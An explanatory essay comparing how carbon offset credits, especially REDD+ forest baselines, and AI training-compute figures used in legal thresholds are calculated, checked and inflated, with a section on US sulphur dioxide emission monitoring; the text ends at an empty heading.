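# Why carbon offset claims were easier to inflate than measurements of AI compute

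## How an offset claim and a compute claim are calculated

A carbon offset is a cut in greenhouse gas emissions that somebody pays for to balance emissions elsewhere. An airline, for example, may offset the emissions from its fuel by paying a project that keeps a tropical forest standing. Offsets are sold as carbon credits, each of which represents one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an AI model. In both fields, outsiders have to trust a number calculated by an interested party.

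Trust in developers' compute figures now has legal consequences. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York has amended its own act to align with California's, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The developer runs the chips and holds the records, so whether these laws apply depends, at least initially, on the developer's own figure.

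Swinfield, Williams and colleagues found in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* that 44 forest projects had together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as independent estimates justified. Compute figures seem harder to misstate because an auditor can count chips, hours and kilowatt-hours, but can't count the trees that would have fallen without the projects. Someone still has to decide which training runs belong in the total and how much credit better algorithms deserve, though, and those decisions may allow compute figures to be inflated too.

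### The offset formula

The standard definitions come from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality rules for credits. In ICVCM's *Core Carbon Principles* (2024), a credit is the difference between emissions in a baseline scenario and emissions under the project, with an adjustment for leakage:

credits = baseline emissions − observed emissions − leakage

Verra, a non-profit that issues credits, applies the same subtraction in *VMD0055*, its module for projects that aim to prevent unplanned deforestation (clearing that no authority has approved).

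Baseline emissions are those that would have occurred without the project. The Integrity Council describes the baseline as the outcome "predicted or assumed" in the absence of the incentive that credits create, with everything else held constant. Verra's *Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Forest Degradation* (2023), the parent document of the module, requires an estimate of baseline emissions before the period they cover. The project estimates how many hectares would have lost their forest, then multiplies that number by the carbon each hectare would release to get a figure in tonnes.

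Observed emissions are also calculated from hectares of forest lost, but analysts estimate those hectares from satellite or aerial images with a resolution of 10 metres or finer. They classify each plot in a sample as cleared or still forest and scale the result up to the whole area. If the sampling error is more than 10 percent either side of the estimate, at 90 percent confidence, Verra's rule raises the estimate of forest lost, which lowers the credits. The project then multiplies the hectares lost by the same carbon figures per hectare that it used for the baseline.

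Leakage is the emissions that a project shifts elsewhere. A farmer who can no longer clear land inside the boundary may clear land outside it, or a fall in local timber supply may lead to more logging in another region. To estimate displacement beyond the project's immediate surroundings, Verra multiplies the difference between baseline and observed clearing by the share of local households that arrived within the past five years and use land in ways that drive deforestation. Part of the leakage deduction therefore depends on the baseline. Verra also reserves a percentage of credits to cover later losses of the same forest, but the example below leaves this out.

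In an invented project, images show that 100 hectares of forest disappeared in a year. Each cleared hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and leakage is a tenth of the difference between baseline and observed emissions. Only the baseline differs between the columns.

| Tonnes of CO₂ | Baseline of 300 hectares | Baseline of 600 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline emissions | 150,000 | 300,000 |
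| Observed emissions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Leakage | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Credits | 90,000 | 225,000 |

Doubling the baseline multiplies the credits by 2.5, even though the leakage deduction has grown as well. Nothing in the forest has changed.

Credits are calculated by subtracting the observed loss from the baseline, so an error in the baseline causes a larger percentage error in the credits. The percentage error in the credits equals the percentage error in the baseline multiplied by baseline ÷ (baseline − observed loss). The same percentage overstatement therefore inflates credits proportionally more for projects that prevent less loss. With a true baseline of 300 hectares and 100 hectares lost, overstating the baseline by 10 percent yields 15 percent more credits. If 270 hectares had been lost, the same overstatement would double the credits. If all 300 had been lost, the project would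 have achieved nothing but would still receive credits for 30 hectares.

### The two compute formulas

Legislators care about what an AI model can do and what harm might follow, but both are hard to assess before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that the best available substitute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It bases this on scaling laws, the empirical finding that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute tracks cost, a legal threshold based on it mostly applies to firms that can afford to comply.

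Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a rough stand-in for capability. Better algorithms lower the compute that a given capability requires, and some models trained with little compute may be dangerous while some trained with a lot are harmless. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Even an accurate compute figure can mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of capability.

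There are two ways to calculate it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out both. One works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

"Chips" is the number of AI processors in the run. Peak speed is the number of operations per second that one chip could perform if it never had to wait, as listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. A chip typically works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the calculation has to use the peak speed for the number format used in the run. Time is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into operations the model requires. It is typically between 20 and 60 percent for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory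 or for an earlier calculation to finish.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020, would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would take roughly 530,000 weeks to reach the Californian threshold.

The other formula ignores the hardware and works from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about four. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these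 only the active ones count. The formula also leaves out the operations that relate the tokens in a passage to one another. This omission is normally small, but it grows with the length of the passages.

Erben and colleagues compare hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of compute for 23 models and report that they differ by a factor of about 1.4. They also cite earlier work that found the two methods agreed within a factor of two even when some inputs were guesses. They state that both methods only approximate the true number of operations.

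Agreement between the hardware formula and the parameter formula can be weaker evidence than it looks. Utilisation is usually calculated by dividing the tokens a run processed per second by the maximum its chips could have processed for a model of that design. The result therefore already depends on the parameter and token counts, and a developer who puts it into the hardware formula will get roughly the same answer as the parameter formula gives. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips or the range typical of similar runs.

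Both compute formulas multiply their terms, so if a developer overstates the number of chips by 10 percent, the total rises by 10 percent. An offset claim is instead calculated by subtracting actual emissions from a baseline, and a modest error in the baseline can double the result.

### Metered, conventional and counterfactual terms

The terms in these formulas differ in how someone could show them to be wrong. A metered term is recorded by an instrument or log as it occurs, so a second party with access could in principle check it. A conventional term is set by rule or by choice. A counterfactual term estimates what would have happened if something had been different. Many terms are a mix of these types.

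| Term | Kind | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline emissions | Counterfactual | A forecast of clearing without the project |
| Observed emissions | Mostly metered, partly conventional | Images of sample plots, field data on carbon, fixed rates of decay |
| Leakage | Partly metered, partly counterfactual | Clearing outside the project, compared with a baseline |
| Chips and time | Metered | Cluster logs, invoices |
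| Peak speed | Conventional | The data sheet, for a chosen number format |
| Utilisation | Metered inside the company, assumed outside it | Training logs, or the range for similar runs |
| Parameters and tokens | Metered | The model file, records of the training data |
| The factor of 6 | Conventional | A simplified count of operations |
| Which runs count | Conventional | A statute, a guideline or the developer's own choice |

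Both fields rely on many conventions, most of them harmless. Verra assumes that roots and dead wood release a tenth of their carbon each year after clearing, and that soil releases a twentieth. Real soil doesn't release carbon on a fixed schedule, but the rule is public and applies to every project under the module, for both the baseline and the observed clearing. Conventions cause problems when the reporting party can choose them, or when readers don't know which one it chose. The last row of the table shows an example. Orrick notes that California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are stages of further training after the main run. Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving such stages out. A developer could truthfully report one figure for a model under California's rule and a lower one under theirs.

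Metered terms can be false. If a developer ran 10,000 chips for 60 days and reported 5,000, the report would conflict with the power bill, the scheduling logs and, if the chips were rented, the owner's invoices. People outside the company may never get access to these records, which is a serious problem, but a correct figure still exists. Once an auditor has established the number of chips and the hours they ran, the remaining room for error is limited, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent and, across its typical range, the highest plausible total is three times the lowest.

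There is no fact against which to check a baseline. *The REDD controversy* (2024), a commentary by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, describes the baseline as "estimated, not measured". One of its examples is a disputed baseline for a project in Tanzania. Historical data put clearing in the project's woodland at about 7 hectares a year, while a comparison forest constructed by independent researchers was losing about 18. Scientists who disputed the researchers' method argued that the data might miss four-fifths of the clearing, which would raise the 7 hectares to 35. The project's own baseline for 2020 was 547 hectares.

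Calyx Global finds that last number hard to believe, since it would require forest to be cleared at about fifteen times even the most generous historical rate. That is a good argument about plausibility, but the project could answer it with another one about new roads or rising crop prices. Nobody can observe what Tanzania would have looked like in 2020 without the project. Better methods can narrow the range of reasonable estimates, and under its newer rules Verra allocates the baseline rather than leaving the forecast to the project, but the baseline is still a forecast. The module's only hard limit is that a project cannot claim to have prevented the loss of more forest than it contains.

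### Who gains from which error

Offset sellers and AI developers also have different incentives to misstate their figures. A seller earns more when the baseline is higher, and a buyer who wants cheap credits has little reason to object. West (2025) traces most of the benefits claimed for forest projects in the voluntary market to "hopeful narratives of stakeholders with clear conflicts of interest", while *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of the research on carbon markets, identifies large companies' demand for cheap, low-quality credits as one reason the problem persists. A developer near a legal threshold gains by understating its compute, since a lower figure may spare it the duties that apply above the threshold. A developer courting investors may gain by overstating or understating, because investors may take a large figure as a sign of resources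 or a small one as a sign of skill. The usual worry with the thresholds is therefore that developers will leave compute out of their reports, which is harder for an auditor to detect than an exaggerated entry.

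## Avoided deforestation credits

REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) projects sell credits for keeping tropical forest standing. West (2025) puts them at nearly a quarter of the voluntary carbon market. The first generation calculated its credits under four Verra methodologies, VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015, for which Verra released a replacement in November 2023. Researchers have since studied enough of these projects to estimate the sources of over-crediting, which means issuing credits for more emission cuts than a project caused. Most of it came from the baseline, and very little came from errors in measuring the forest.

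### How a first-generation project set its baseline

Verra required the land to be fully forested when a project began, so the land had next to no history of deforestation. The developer had to use the history of a reference area instead, usually a larger region where, at least in principle, people had been clearing forest under similar pressures. VM0006 and VM0015 generally required the reference area to match the project within 10 percent on features such as slope and elevation. VM0007 allowed 20 percent, and VM0009 set no numerical limit. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) describes Verra project 934 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose reference area was about 650 kilometres away. The reference area apparently had more people and better access to large markets than the project area.

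Next the developer measured how much forest the reference area had lost, typically over about ten years, using satellite images and its own classification method. It then forecast future losses, either by using the historical average, which was simplest, or by fitting a curve to past clearing and extending it. VM0006 allowed a trend only if it was statistically significant, and required the developer to use the low end of the forecast if the trend was rising. VM0015 had no such test and also allowed simulation models. VM0007 also allowed forecasts based on population growth. VM0009 required a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises almost exponentially in its early part, so a project that began on that part of the curve could forecast rapidly accelerating deforestation.

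The forecast covered the reference area, so the developer then had to estimate how much of the clearing would have happened inside the project. Under VM0006 and VM0009, the developer applied the reference area's rate in proportion to the project's size. VM0007 and VM0015 called for a risk map. Software scored each small square of land by how likely people were to clear it, using features such as distance to roads and rivers, and the forecast clearing was assigned to the riskiest squares first. The project's baseline was the forecast clearing that fell inside its boundary.

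Developers had to test these maps against a past period by comparing the squares the software predicted would be cleared with the squares people actually cleared. A score of 100 percent means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. VM0007 and VM0015 originally required a score of 40 to 80 percent, depending on the landscape. Later versions lowered the minimum to the share of the region that had changed during the earlier period used to build the map, so if 5 percent of the region had changed, a map scoring 5 percent passed. West, Bomfim and Haya cite a review of nine projects that had passed validation, in which the best map scored 11.7 percent and three scored below 1 percent.

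Finally, the developer subtracted the clearing observed inside the project, as in the offset formula. Only this step used data from after the project began.

West, Bomfim and Haya tested how much these choices mattered by building seven alternative baselines for each of four projects, one for each methodology. They applied every methodology to every project, with two settings for all but VM0009. The table gives hectares of forecast clearing over each project's first five years.

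| Project | Methodology used | Official baseline | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1396, Colombia | VM0006 | 6,428 | 840 | 2,373 |
| 1112, Brazil | VM0007 | 3,199 | 311 | 8,713 |
| 934, DR Congo | VM0009 | 30,544 | 10,020 | 28,887 |
| 944, Peru | VM0015 | 17,056 | 2,843 | 21,466 |

Over the full periods studied, the highest alternative baseline was on average more than 14 times the lowest. Even a small decision could produce a gap this large. For the Brazilian project, under VM0007 and with the same past clearing, one algorithm for drawing the risk map gave a baseline of 8,713 hectares and another gave 320. Both algorithms came from the same commercial software package, which many developers used.

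The evidence is consistent with developers choosing the methodology that paid best. Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were below the official one by the end of the period studied. Swinfield and colleagues also find that most projects could have used another approved methodology, or other settings, that would have given a more credible figure. For four projects, the VM0006 methodology gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of independent researchers. Certifiers had little reason to object, because they too earn more when projects issue more credits.

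A developer who wanted a high baseline had many ways to get one, but a high baseline doesn't prove that its developer sought it. Verra meant VM0006 for landscapes where small clearings are scattered through the forest, so not every project could choose among all four methodologies. The Brazilian developer could have claimed far more than it did. The Colombian project's official baseline was about seven times what the researchers obtained with the same methodology, so the choice of methodology can't explain the gap. West, Bomfim and Haya attribute some of these differences to different forest data and unclear instructions.

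### Comparing projects with forests nobody protected

Independent researchers estimate the baseline afterwards from matched controls, which are unprotected areas that resembled the project area before the project began. They use later forest loss in these areas to estimate what the project area would have lost without protection. Because the measurements cover the same years, a fall in crop prices or a change of government affects both the controls and the project.

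Researchers choose controls in different ways. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) placed circles the size of each project at random across its country. They then used a technique called synthetic control to look for a weighted mix of a few circles that matched the project's past deforestation and other features. In their own method, Swinfield and colleagues pair 30-metre squares inside the project with squares outside it that are in the same country and type of ecosystem and have a similar elevation, slope, travel time and forest history. They exclude land within 5 kilometres of any REDD+ project, where displaced clearing might raise forest losses. They repeat the pairing 100 times on random samples and discard any sample in which the two sides still differ noticeably.

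Swinfield and colleagues combined the results of six such evaluations, covering 44 projects, or 45 percent of those that had produced credits by 2020. Thirty-six lost less forest than their controls, and eight lost more, one of them by a statistically significant amount. The reduction was statistically significant in only 12 of the 42 projects for which the researchers could calculate a confidence interval, so the evidence that REDD+ protected forests is stronger for the projects as a group than for most of them individually.

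In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times the savings that were justified, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5. The average of the individual projects' ratios was much lower, at 4.1 (interval 2.7 to 7.0), because a handful of very large issuers account for most of the excess. A buyer would therefore have done better picking a project at random than picking a credit at random. Without the nine largest issuers, the ratio for the total drops to about 4.0.

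Even the 4.1 figure makes the group look somewhat better than it was, because it excludes the projects that did worse than their controls, for which no meaningful ratio exists. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru, however, saved more forest than they claimed.

### Where the excess came from

Project 958 in Peru took its reference area from land just outside its boundary. That land was much easier to reach than the project. The average journey to a health facility, which the researchers use as a stand-in for access to markets, took 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. The reference area was also 78 percent forested at the start of its measurement period, while the project was 95 percent forested at the start of its own. People clear the forest they can reach, so the developer used the deforestation history of land that was more exposed to clearing than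 the project. The matched controls were scattered across Peru but closely resembled the project on every feature the researchers measured.

The same bias appears across the 17 projects that published usable maps of their reference areas. In 82 percent of them, the reference area contained places easier to reach than anywhere in the project. Reference areas lost a median of 0.69 percent of their forest a year, compared with 0.41 percent for matched controls, though with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant.

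Swinfield and colleagues traced the sources of the excess for these 17 projects. The certified figures implied that the median project had prevented the loss of 0.95 percent of its forest each year, while comparison with matched controls supported a figure of 0.18 percent. The researchers started from the lower figure and swapped in the projects' own inputs one at a time.

| Calculation | Avoided loss, % a year | Share of the gap |
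|---|---|---|
| Matched controls minus project, both from a European Union forest map | 0.18 | |
| Use the developer's figure for clearing inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Replace matched controls with the developer's reference area | 0.64 | +57% |
| Adjust the reference area's losses to the developer's kind of map | 0.35 | −37% |
| Replace the reference area's past losses with the certified baseline | 0.95 | +78% |

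Developers reported slightly less clearing inside their projects than the European map shows, but this barely affects the result, which depends much more on the choice of comparison forest. The fourth row adjusts for the tendency of developers' maps to record less clearing than the European map, which probably applied in the reference areas too. Project documents don't report the losses developers saw there, so Swinfield and colleagues inferred them by multiplying the European figures by 0.58, the median ratio between the two kinds of map inside the projects. This lowers the avoided loss to 0.35 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining gap between that figure and 0.95 percent to the models developers used to project past clearing forward.

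The 78 percent is therefore a residual, and it depends heavily on that one inferred ratio. Without the adjustment, the figures would go directly from 0.64 to 0.95, and forward modelling would explain about 40 percent of the gap. The 57 percent for reference areas is also uncertain. The researchers measured losses in the reference areas during the historical period but losses in the controls during the project, so part of that share may reflect a change in clearing over time rather than a poor choice of location. Most of the individual steps are not statistically significant, although the overall gap between 0.18 and 0.95 is.

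It is not settled how much of the error came from the reference areas and how much from the models. But both are part of the baseline, which nobody could check and which accounts for nearly all of the error. The observed loss, the only term an auditor can check against images, contributes about 2 percent.

### Objections to the matched controls

All of this assumes that the matched controls are sound. People in the carbon market have disputed that, mostly in response to West, Wunder and colleagues. The version of their study published in *Science* found some evidence of reduced deforestation at only 8 of 26 project sites, and estimated that only about 6 percent of the 89 million credits the projects had expected to generate reflected real savings. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) called for the study to be retracted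 or heavily revised.

Some of their complaints concern arithmetic. West's team compared the real savings with the credits that projects expected to issue, though they issued fewer. It also added clearing from before the projects began to their baselines, so each hectare saved counted for less carbon. Correcting both mistakes raises the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent. Calyx Global calls the difference immaterial, and it is for the overall verdict, since either figure leaves more than 90 percent of the credits unsupported. But it can matter a lot for single projects. On the corrected numbers, project 958 saved about 920,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and issued about 567,000 credits. Its reference area was a poor match, but that alone doesn't show that it over-claimed.

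The objections to the choice of controls are stronger. Project 934 in the Democratic Republic of Congo protects dense rainforest and was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active. Of the four areas that West's team used as its control, three were savanna woodland and none lay in a logging concession, so the comparison provides little evidence of whether the project stopped any logging. Permian Global's *Response to West et al. (2023)*, a letter from a company that develops forest projects, describes a Colombian project whose most heavily weighted control lay 900 kilometres away in the Amazon. Distance alone is a weak objection, as the reference area next to project 958 shows, but a different type of forest under different laws is a serious one.

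Mitchard and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the choice of controls. West's team had favoured controls whose surroundings had been cleared at similar rates to the project's surroundings. When the critics dropped that preference, the conclusion reversed for 7 projects. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more. The critics then tested whether clearing in each control had tracked clearing in its project in the years before the project began, and 24 of 30 controls failed. They set one of the two pass marks partly by eye, so the exact count should be treated with some caution, but West's own test was plainly too lenient. It accepted any mismatch smaller than 0.5 percent of the project's area, and ten of the project areas had lost less forest than that in total.

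Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) generalizes this argument. Researchers who build synthetic controls also choose which areas to consider and how closely they must match, and could make the choices that give the answer they want, which is what critics of REDD+ say about developers. Because counterfactuals are "by definition, unobservable", Verra considers a synthetic control no more credible than a properly built baseline. Counterfactuals are indeed unobservable, but Verra's conclusion doesn't follow, because the two approaches can be tested against each other, as described below.

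Another objection is that the satellite maps miss clearing. West's team used a map called Global Forest Change, whose makers warn against measuring areas by simply counting its squares. Mitchard and colleagues work out what this does to a comparison. If the map has the same error rates in the project and in its control, then

apparent difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

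where the detection rate is the share of real clearing that the map records and the false alarm rate is the share of intact forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. In dry African woodland, one study put these at 0.19 and 0.08, so a project that had stopped all clearing would seem to have stopped only 11 percent of it. In wet tropical forest the rates are 0.83 and 0.002, and the same project would seem to have stopped 83 percent. Errors like these can hide most of a success in dry woodland. In wet forest they come nowhere near explaining a tenfold excess.

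Swinfield and colleagues tested the broader claim that global maps record less deforestation than developers' own maps. For 36 projects, they compared the clearing that developers reported inside project boundaries with that shown on the European Union's map. The median was 0.26 percent a year on the European map and 0.17 percent in the developers' reports. The typical difference within a project was 0.13 percentage points, which would explain about a sixth of the gap between 0.18 and 0.95 percent if it held for the smaller group of 17 projects. With a broader definition of forest that includes degraded land, the two sources no longer differed significantly.

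This only partly answers Mitchard and colleagues, who criticized a different map. The European map covers moist forest, whereas the worst error rates came from dry woodland. The researchers also could not run the test on reference areas, because developers rarely reported the losses there. Still, three of the six evaluations used the European map, and they also found over-crediting.

Developers may know about threats to their forests that no global dataset records, such as a planned road or a land dispute. If they tend to choose places under unusual threat, comparisons with matched controls will understate what their projects achieved. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They compared it with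 accessibility, one of the strongest known causes of deforestation. According to the University of Oxford's summary, the hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong for many projects. Some developers may still be right about their own forests, and the study found some projects that deserved more credits than they received.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Five of the rebuttal's eleven authors work for Space Intelligence, which sells monitoring data for projects of this kind, and another is an unpaid member of a Verra advisory group. Five of the six evaluations share at least one author with the synthesis that combines them, and several of the synthesis's authors help to run a charity that promotes one of the methods. "Independent" here means independent of the projects. The sixth evaluation, by a separate group, reaches a similar conclusion. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity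 research centre, it found a measurable impact in only 19 percent of projects.

### How far to trust the corrected figure

In its letter, Permian Global suggested settling the argument with Verra by testing the competing methods on forests that have no project. In such a forest, what would have happened without a project is what did happen, so it can be observed. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, ran this test on 27 areas across the wet tropics. They treated each area as if a project had started there in 2011, estimated its baseline for the next ten years by several methods, and compared the estimates with the actual clearing.

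| Method | Fit (1 is perfect) | Average error, percentage points a year | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three forecasts from past clearing | 0.13 to 0.51 | 0.77 to 0.90 | Too low, by 0.21 to 0.85 |
| Matched controls, measured afterwards | 0.85 | 0.48 | Too high, by 0.30 |

Matched controls did clearly better than the other approach. The team was testing a method that some of its members had developed, and it did not test synthetic controls, but anyone can repeat the test with other methods.

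Matched controls set the baseline too high on average, which would make projects look better than they were. If the same bias affects the evaluations of real projects, the true excess is larger than 10.7. The simple forecasts, which nobody stood to profit from, were too low. The freedom to choose among models, together with a reason to prefer high answers, explains why certified baselines were so consistently too high better than unreliable forecasting alone does. The comparison isn't exact, since these forecasts were simpler than Verra's and covered a single decade in which clearing may have sped up.

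The average error of 0.48 percentage points a year is also larger than the median project's effect, which was estimated at 0.18 points using matched controls. The corrected figure for a single project is therefore weak evidence. Averaging over 44 projects will cancel many of the errors, but not a bias that all of the controls share.

The corrected total is also a counterfactual estimate, which partly explains its wide interval. The ratio's divisor is the deforestation that the projects actually avoided. This is a small difference between two larger quantities, so modest errors in the baseline change the ratio a lot. Put the other way around, the controls justify about 9 percent of what the projects claimed, with an interval from roughly 4 to 19 percent. Swinfield and colleagues obtained this interval by repeatedly redrawing their sample of projects, so it shows how much the answer depends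 on which projects they studied. It doesn't allow for a flaw common to all the controls, so the real uncertainty is wider. Such a flaw would have to be enormous to reconcile the claims with the evidence, but no future measurement can settle whether 10.7 is the exact ratio.

### Jurisdiction-wide baselines

Verra's replacement methodology, VM0048, removes most of the developer's choices. The reference area is now the whole jurisdiction, such as a state or province. The forecast is the jurisdiction's average rate of clearing over the previous five or six years, so it can't accelerate the way a logistic curve can. Contractors with no stake in the number of credits analyse the data and draw the risk map used to divide the expected clearing among projects. According to Calyx Global, a baseline now lasts six years instead of ten. If the breakdown of the 17 projects is even roughly right, these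 changes address the largest sources of excess.

The baseline is still a forecast, however, and it is wrong whenever future deforestation differs from past deforestation. In Brazil, for example, government policy cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, and projects whose baselines drew on the earlier, higher rates could claim credit for that reduction. A jurisdiction-wide average fixed in 2004 would also have been too high. Swinfield and colleagues report that in jurisdictions with no crediting programme, actual clearing has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent.

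One proposal is to issue credits by comparing each project with matched control forests, measured afterwards. This need not delay payment, because projects already have to wait for images of their own forest before they can issue credits. But developers would no longer know in advance roughly how many credits to expect, which would make it harder to raise money. West, Wunder and colleagues, who favour measuring afterwards, concede that a long project may run out of suitable controls, and that somebody could deliberately damage a control forest to make the project look good.

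VM0048 also lets developers choose where to set up a project. A developer may know that a forest is safe for reasons that the risk map misses, and can then claim credits for avoiding the clearing that the map assigns to it. Governments can similarly choose when to enrol. A government that expects deforestation to fall anyway has the most to gain from a baseline set by average past rates, and the prospect of enrolling might even encourage extra clearing beforehand, which would raise that baseline.

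## Sulphur dioxide trading in the United States

Forest credits differ from compute figures in many ways, so comparing the two can't show that the baseline alone made the credits easier to inflate. The American sulphur dioxide market of the 1990s allows a cleaner comparison. One law covered both power plants that had to take part and others that volunteered. Both groups emitted the same gas and measured it with the same kind of monitor. The total amount of pollution depended on a guess about what plants would otherwise have emitted only in the case of the volunteers. The comparison is not quite a controlled experiment, because the volunteers selected themselves, but that self-selection turned out to be the main problem with letting plants volunteer.

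### Compulsory and voluntary participants

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Plants receive allowances, each of which permits one ton of emissions (a US ton, about 0.9 tonnes). They can trade or save allowances, but at the end of each year they must hold at least one for every ton they emitted. From 1995 to 1999 the programme was compulsory only for the 263 dirtiest large generating units, at 110 plants, though the owners of those units could volunteer others they controlled. All fossil-fuel plants joined in 2000. The main study of the volunteered units is Montero's *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, a 1998 working paper published in a journal in 1999.

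Regulators based allowances for both compulsory and voluntary units on past fuel use. For compulsory units, the calculation only divided up a total that Congress had in effect already set, so a unit that would have cut its emissions anyway got a windfall without raising the total. Each volunteer, however, brought extra allowances into the market, which another plant could use to emit more. Overall emissions were unaffected only if a volunteer's allowances equalled what it would have emitted outside the programme, an amount no monitor can record.

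### Measuring what leaves the stack

The law requires continuous emission monitoring. Instruments in the smokestack record the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas, and multiplying the two gives the tons emitted. Every day, operators test the instruments with gases of known concentration, and every quarter they repeat the test at three points across the instrument's range. Once or twice a year, qualified testers bring their own equipment and measure the same stack by a method that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. EPA (2022) gives the formula for this accuracy audit:

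error = (difference between the two averages + confidence term) ÷ reference average

The confidence term is larger when the test runs disagree with one another, so a monitor can't easily pass just because its errors happen to average out. A monitor passes with an error of 10 percent or less, and an error of 7.5 percent or less lets the plant wait a year for its next audit instead of six months. To prevent under-reporting, the operator of a monitor that reads low may have to scale up every later reading until the next audit.

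The monitors were accurate from the start. According to *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997), monitors passed 98.1 percent of accuracy audits between January 1995 and June 1996, and in 94.5 percent they met the stricter standard that qualified them for less frequent testing. In 2021 the median error was 3.5 percent for sulphur dioxide concentration and 2.2 percent for gas flow.

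Those medians leave out audits that plants passed under a more lenient standard for clean stacks. According to EPA's *Alternate performance specifications for relative accuracy* (2022), a stack at 250 parts per million or less can pass if the average difference is no more than 15 parts per million. A quarter of the sulphur dioxide audits passed between 2010 and 2021 relied on this standard. At a stack emitting 30 parts per million, it would allow an error of 50%. But the programme limits total tons, and such a stack emits few of them, so a large percentage error there matters less than a small one at a dirty plant. The differences also centre on zero, which suggests that operators weren't using the standard to under-report emissions.

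### Making a broken meter expensive

Any metering system needs a rule for hours with no reading. If a missing hour counted as zero, a plant could save allowances by switching off its monitor. If it counted as an average hour, the plant could still gain by losing the readings from its highest-emission hours. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* treats a unit without satisfactory data as "operating in an uncontrolled manner" for the whole period. The detailed rules, in the *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* of the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), are milder for plants whose monitors rarely fail. Availability in the table is the share of operating hours with valid readings, normally over the last 8,760 operating hours.

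| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Concentration the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90 to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 90 to 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
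| 80 to 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The highest concentration the unit could potentially emit |

Suppose that a unit normally emits 400 parts per million but could emit 2,000. If its monitor worked less than 80 percent of the time, the owner would have to surrender five times the usual number of allowances for each missing hour, so the owner has a reason to repair the monitor quickly. Short gaps are easier to exploit. A plant with a reliable monitor could in principle lose a few hours of high readings and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. If it did so often, though, the monitor's availability would fall and the harsher rules would apply.

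A regulator of AI training could similarly assume that every chip ran at full speed during any hours missing from a computing cluster's logs.

Plants now rarely need these rules. In the second quarter of 1996, they substituted data less than 3 percent of the time. From 2015 to 2019, they did so 0.9 percent of the time for sulphur dioxide concentration, and no more than 0.2 percent of the data came from the rules most likely to overstate emissions (EPA, 2021). Median availability for sulphur dioxide monitors was 99.8 percent at the end of 2020, according to another EPA analysis (2021).

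A plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes $2,000 for each excess ton, and EPA deducts the same number of tons from its future allowances. Allowances cost $129 on average in 1995, so buying enough of them was far cheaper than paying the penalty. Congress indexed the penalty to inflation, and PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* puts it at about $5,200 for 2026. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2023) reports full compliance by power plants in the trading programmes.

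### Checking the numbers and checking the plants

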